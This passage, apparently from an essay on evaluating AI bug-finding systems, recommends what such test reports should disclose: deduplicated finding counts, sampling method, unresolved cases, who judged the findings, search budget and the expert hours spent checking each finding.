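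Anyone publishing such a test should therefore give the number of findings before and after merging duplicates, explain how the sample was drawn, and report the unresolved cases. Readers also need to know who judged the findings and whether those judged "just a bug" count as correct. It would help if maintainers and an outside firm both judged some of the same findings.

The report should also state the search budget, because a higher limit can improve a result as much as a better model. It should include the hours experts spent on each finding, including the false ones. Recording those hours takes the tester no extra work, and a maintainer could use them to estimate how long the system's reports would take to check.
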